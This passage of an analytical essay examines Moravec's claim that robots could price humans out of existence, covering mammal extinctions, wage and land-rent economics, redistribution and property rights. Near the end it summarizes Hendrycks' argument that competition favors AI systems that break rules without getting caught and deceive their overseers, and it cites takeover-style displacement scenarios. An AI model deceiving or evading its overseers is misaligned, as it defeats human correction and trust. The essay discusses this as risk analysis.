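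Competition can also limit a group without destroying it. Tarquini and colleagues found that new sparassodont species formed more slowly when there were already many sparassodonts, perhaps because few niches were left, although shrinking geographical ranges could produce the same pattern. Pedersen, Sandel and Svenning (2014), in *Macroecological Evidence for Competitive Regional-Scale Interactions*, used the Interchange to study competition between the dog and cat branches of placental carnivores. Most families in the dog branch reached tropical South America, but only one in the cat branch did, so the researchers could compare the region with places where the dog branch had more competitors. They reported evidence that competition affects how many species of each branch live in a region, though both branches still live on several continents.

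Introduced species offer a better test, because the newcomers and natives certainly met. Faurby and Svenning likened the Interchange to many invasions that humans have caused in formerly isolated regions, where predation and other feeding relationships have had powerful effects. Australia provides a case closer to Moravec's, since the thylacine, a marsupial predator, and the Tasmanian devil disappeared from the mainland after people brought the dingo, a placental. Both survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached, so competition with dingoes may have contributed to their disappearance from the mainland. However, Tarquini and colleagues think growing human activity and climate change are more likely causes, and they doubt that placentals always displace marsupials and their relatives.

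Moravec's passage also mentions the many species humans have harmed, but much of that harm came from hunting. Faurby and Svenning think human hunters probably killed off most of the southern mammals that had spread to North America. Those extinctions show what a more capable species can do to others, but they are not examples of competitive displacement.

In May 2000, two members of the mailing list where readers discussed Moravec's work debated whether survival requires change. Moravec had written that even an immortal could not hope to survive unchanged. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that some species have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years, while others are less than a million years old. He concluded that the choice might be to "adapt or stagnate" rather than to adapt or perish, and that there might be a niche for those who refuse to change. Robin Hanson, an economist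 at George Mason University, answered that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around, so the chance of finding such a niche "may be rather small".

Hanson was right that Finney had picked examples that survived. But Hanson's own count covers extinctions from every cause, including climate, meteorites and predators, over an immense period, and some of the species it counts as lost evolved into others. The count is a reason to doubt that any species lasts forever, though it is little evidence of how often better competitors cause extinctions. Finney's argument has a limit too, because a niche protects a species only while no stronger competitor wants the resources in it.

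### Which facts the comparison needed

Moravec's argument doesn't depend on the pouched deer, since a continent of mixed mammals would illustrate it equally well. The "few thousand years" matters slightly more, because it makes replacement look too fast for the losing species to adjust. Humans would have far more time to respond to a process lasting millions of years, although Moravec based his timetable for robots on computer speeds, not the fossil record.

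Moravec's comparison depends on competition having caused the extinctions. If climate had already removed the sparassodonts, or if predators killed the hoofed mammals, South America is no longer evidence of how much a slight competitive advantage can do. The rule would then need other examples, and the only others in the passage are the species harmed by humans.

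## Would a free market in robots price humans out of existence?

Moravec's economic argument doesn't depend on the comparison with mammals. Robots hold wages down, because nobody will pay a person more than a robot costs for the same job. They also push up the price of land and energy, because firms that use robots can earn more from both than a human household can. People who live on wages starve if their pay falls below the cost of staying alive.

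Suppose a hectare of land can either feed one person or earn a robot firm $100 a year as a site for solar panels and computers. Firms will pay almost $100 a year to rent it, and anyone who wants to grow food there must match that rent. If a robot that does a person's job costs $10 a year, the wage for that job cannot exceed $10 a year. That is too little to buy enough food, so the worker starves even if they keep the job.

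A person who owns a hectare does not starve, because they can farm it. Taxes could protect everyone else. If there are 20 hectares for each person, together earning $2,000 a year, a 5 percent tax on those earnings gives everyone $100, about the rent of one hectare (ignoring the tax's effect on rents). If the land's earnings and rents rose tenfold, the same tax would give everyone $1,000, still about the rent of one hectare, while a pension fixed at $100 would cover the rent on only a tenth of a hectare.

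### How low could wages go?

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, also treat the cost of a machine as a ceiling on the wage for the job it can do. In the past, workers escaped the ceiling by moving to jobs that machines could not do. If machines can do every job, workers will have no such jobs to move to, and wages may fall below the subsistence wage, the least a person needs to stay alive.

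They estimate that if the cost of the machines halved every two years, this would take 2 log₂(m/s) years, where m is today's cost of replacing a worker in the job most expensive to automate, and s is the cost of keeping that worker alive. Even if m were a billion dollars and s a thousand dollars, it would take only about 40 years.

Wages could also fall that low while some jobs still needed people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to press the machines' "on" switch every morning. The job is essential, but many people compete for very few such positions. People might prefer a human priest or judge, and enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages above subsistence. But customers would need to be able to tell humans from machines, still prefer a human when a machine did better work, and have the money to pay.

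Better technology also makes many goods cheaper, so falling wages would make people starve only if they fell faster than the cost of living. Korinek and Juelfs think wages are likely to fall that fast if machines keep improving, relative to humans, at turning energy and raw materials into output.

In his 1993 essay, Moravec imagined robots filling warehouses with goods that no human could buy. Korinek and Juelfs reject the idea that an economy needs human customers, because machines can make things for other machines, with server farms replacing farms that grow food. This makes the scenario in Moravec's book more worrying than the one in his essay, because firms that don't need human customers can keep bidding for land after people have run out of money.

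### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Some economists reply that people will always have something to sell. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. In the example, a firm that hires a person for $9 can send a $10 robot to do something else. The firm saves a dollar and the worker earns $9, but the worker still cannot pay $100 for land.

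The principle implies that some trade will be gainful, but not that wages will cover subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs point out that trade theorists take a country's workers as given and ask how best to use them, even if they "earn a pittance". Trade theorists do not usually consider whether the workers' earnings cover the cost of keeping them alive.

Comparative advantage also doesn't reserve any kind of work for people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains that when two countries trade two goods, a country with enough resources may produce both and set their relative price. In an economy with enormous computing power, machines are in that country's position, so they may do the same work people do.

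### Would workers gain from full automation?

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, though some of it may take a great deal of computing power. The amount of each kind of work done is L + Q/α, where L is human labor, Q is the computing power used for it, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of labor. As computing power grows, computers take over at least part of each kind of "bottleneck" work, which is work that growth would stall without, such as producing energy. People may keep some other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance.

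In this model, wages never rise above the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. They do not fall to zero, because computing power remains scarce and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would together perform at most about 10²⁸.

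Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation. A group of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that in the rest of the economy, the move would raise total output. In an efficient market no such gains remain, so they must already earn at least as much.

If this result held in general, it would refute Moravec. But Restrepo assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources, and he concedes that the logic "breaks down" if production also needs other resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Moravec's argument is about that situation. In the example, workers who wanted to farm without robots would still have to pay almost $100 for each hectare.

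Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and the returns to land would still rise, and people own the land. But that sum can rise without everyone gaining. In the example, landowners collect the higher rents and people without land get nothing.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that his results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. They also doubt that workers would gain from further automation, because Restrepo compares full automation with none at all, while today's economy is already partly automated.

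Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a result closer to Moravec's. In its simulations, full automation arrives within either five or twenty years, and wages collapse as it approaches. A fixed supply of a resource such as minerals worsens the outlook for wages and eventually stops growth. Slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but the share of output lost would grow over time.

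One of Moravec's ideas supports a more hopeful model. "Moravec's paradox" is the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are often harder to automate than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's economy. If computing power is limited, human labor can survive because those tasks take too much of it to automate. Even if computing power is unlimited, human labor survives as long as at least one of those tasks is impossible to automate. Moravec expected robots to overcome the difficulty by 2040, so the paradox counts against his forecast only if he was wrong about that.

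Cheap AI may also put fewer people out of work than expensive AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulated a job market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, but by 9.2 points when it cost as much as a person. With the cheaper AI, firms expanded to 312 positions, and people filled some of the new ones. At equal cost, firms had only 277 positions, and AI still filled many of the openings because it applied constantly and did not have to search for them.

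The size of the effect depended on how strongly demand for the firms' products responded to price. With AI at 70 percent of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 points when demand responded least and hardly at all when it responded most. Fofanah describes the numbers as illustrations of a mechanism rather than estimates for real markets. They also have little bearing on Moravec's argument, because the model omits land and fixes wages, so wages cannot fall toward the cost of AI. Someone who keeps a job in the model could still be unable to afford food in the market Moravec describes.

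### Would a little property be enough?

Restrepo's answer about landowners resembles one the economist Bryan Caplan gave in a May 2011 Econlib post. Caplan was replying to the writer Matt Yglesias, who thought a future of rich owners and poor workers called for socialism. Caplan granted that people who owned only their labor would be poor. But he wrote that in such a productive world, "labor + token non-labor assets = riches", and that a slight charitable impulse among the better-off would take care of everyone else.

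A reader named Vladimir objected that the land people need for subsistence would become exorbitantly expensive. Others replied that people could live in taller buildings or at sea, or that billions of robots could fit into server farms in a few places and leave the rest of the land to humans. These replies may hold for housing, but they work less well for food and energy, because server farms need power and solar panels compete with crops for sunlit land.

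Whether a small holding is enough therefore depends on what it contains. In the example, someone with $50 a year from savings starves, even though that is five times the highest possible wage, while someone who owns a hectare is safe however high rents rise. Shares in the robot firms or a land fund would also help, as long as they paid enough and their income kept up with rents. Caplan's argument works for people who own such assets before prices rise sharply, but workers who start with nothing could hardly buy them later on $10 a year.

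Charity could support people without property. If the owners of the 20 hectares gave away 5 percent of what the land earned, they would provide the same $100 as the tax. The sum is small for the owners, but the recipients would depend on them to keep giving it.

### Would property rights and taxes last?

Legal title to land protects its owner only while someone enforces it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, generates the taxable profits and runs the security forces, governments lose that reason to serve citizens.

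One precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Moravec used the Gulf oil states as a model for comfortable retirement. Oil money can support citizens well, but it also reduces their influence over the government that pays them. Even totalitarian governments have so far needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A state with automated police and soldiers might not have that check on its power.

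Moravec's taxes and pensions would add to this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who can no longer earn a living rely on the government for income. The government therefore gains economic power over them while they lose the economic power they had over it.

Ownership might not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports their point about power, but it is weaker evidence that humans would not survive, since the aristocrats did not starve.

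Owners may also resist the taxes. Caplan warned that people threatened with expropriation would invest less, move their capital abroad or even reprogram their robots for civil war. He was writing about socialism, and a 5 percent tax is much milder. Korinek and Juelfs recommend taxing land, among other things, because a tax does not reduce its fixed supply. Land also cannot move abroad, which would ease Moravec's worry that companies would leave places that taxed them heavily.

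Competition between countries creates another problem. The 2023 Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two states run by AI in which humans no longer contribute much. One devotes itself to meeting its people's every need, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful, might take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own humans.

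How quickly this happens depends on how much the generous state spends on its people. Suppose it spends 5 percent of what it could have invested, so its economy grows by 19 percent a year while the frugal state's grows by 20 percent. After a century, the frugal economy is about 2.3 times as large. This is a serious disadvantage, but it builds slowly enough for the two states to agree on a minimum level of support. If the generous state spent half its potential investment on its people and grew by only 10 percent a year, it would fall that far behind in about ten years.

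### The argument in later work on AI

Researchers on AI risk have made similar arguments, mostly without mentioning Moravec's passage. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe an "economic displacement of humans" that leaves most people with "no power to bid" for the survival of their species. In their scenario, automated corporations take over mining, drilling, forestry and manufacturing. Once these corporations can sustain and expand an economy on their own, humans have nothing to offer them in trade. The corporations' resource use or waste could then make the planet dangerous for people.

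Critch and Krueger cite Joy's article, but only in a list of works on unemployment caused by automation. They cite Moravec's *Mind Children*, but not *Robot*, the book that contains the passage. They credit a paper by Alan Turing from about 1951 with the idea that machines could become too powerful for humans to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues, who cite neither Moravec nor Joy, make the argument closest to the one in Moravec's second paragraph. In their most extreme scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is wealthy. They add that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because human customers would have so little to spend.

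*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give governments a chance to set up taxes or spread ownership. But a pause that came after robots had become cheaper than people would not help, because the ceiling on wages would already be in place.

### Why AI is not an invading species

People build, own and regulate AI systems and shape their aims through training, whereas nobody did any of this for the cats and dogs that reached South America.

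Training is a weaker protection than it seems, because Moravec's mechanism applies even to obedient machines. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants will still offer almost $100 for the hectare if the owner wants profit. To protect people who cannot pay, owners would have to give up some profit, or governments would have to force them to.

Competition may also weaken people's control over what they build. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and militaries will copy the systems that perform best and fall behind if they refuse to hand over decisions. He compares an AI system instructed not to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better and spread. On this view, competition determines which of the systems people design will survive. Hendrycks makes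 this argument in his introduction without mentioning Moravec or Joy.

Which systems this selection favors depends on what customers and governments reward. If they can detect systems that break rules and penalize their owners, obedient systems will spread instead. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to deceive the people overseeing them, which would make detection harder. His argument also requires several competing developers. He describes an optimistic scenario in which one careful laboratory dominates the market and its intentions shape most AI systems, but he considers it highly improbable.

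### Jobs and pay in late 2026

AI can do much more paid work than it could a year ago. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in results that Anthropic published in November 2026. Yet US unemployment was only 4.0 percent that month, according to HRD America (December 2026). Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times (December 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We can't tell from these figures whether Moravec was right. The index covers remote projects, not physical work, and a high score does not mean that wages have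 fallen to the cost of AI. Wages can fall while unemployment stays low, and labor's share can shrink for reasons other than AI, or while pay is rising. None of the figures measures whether robot firms are making land, food or energy too expensive for people to buy.
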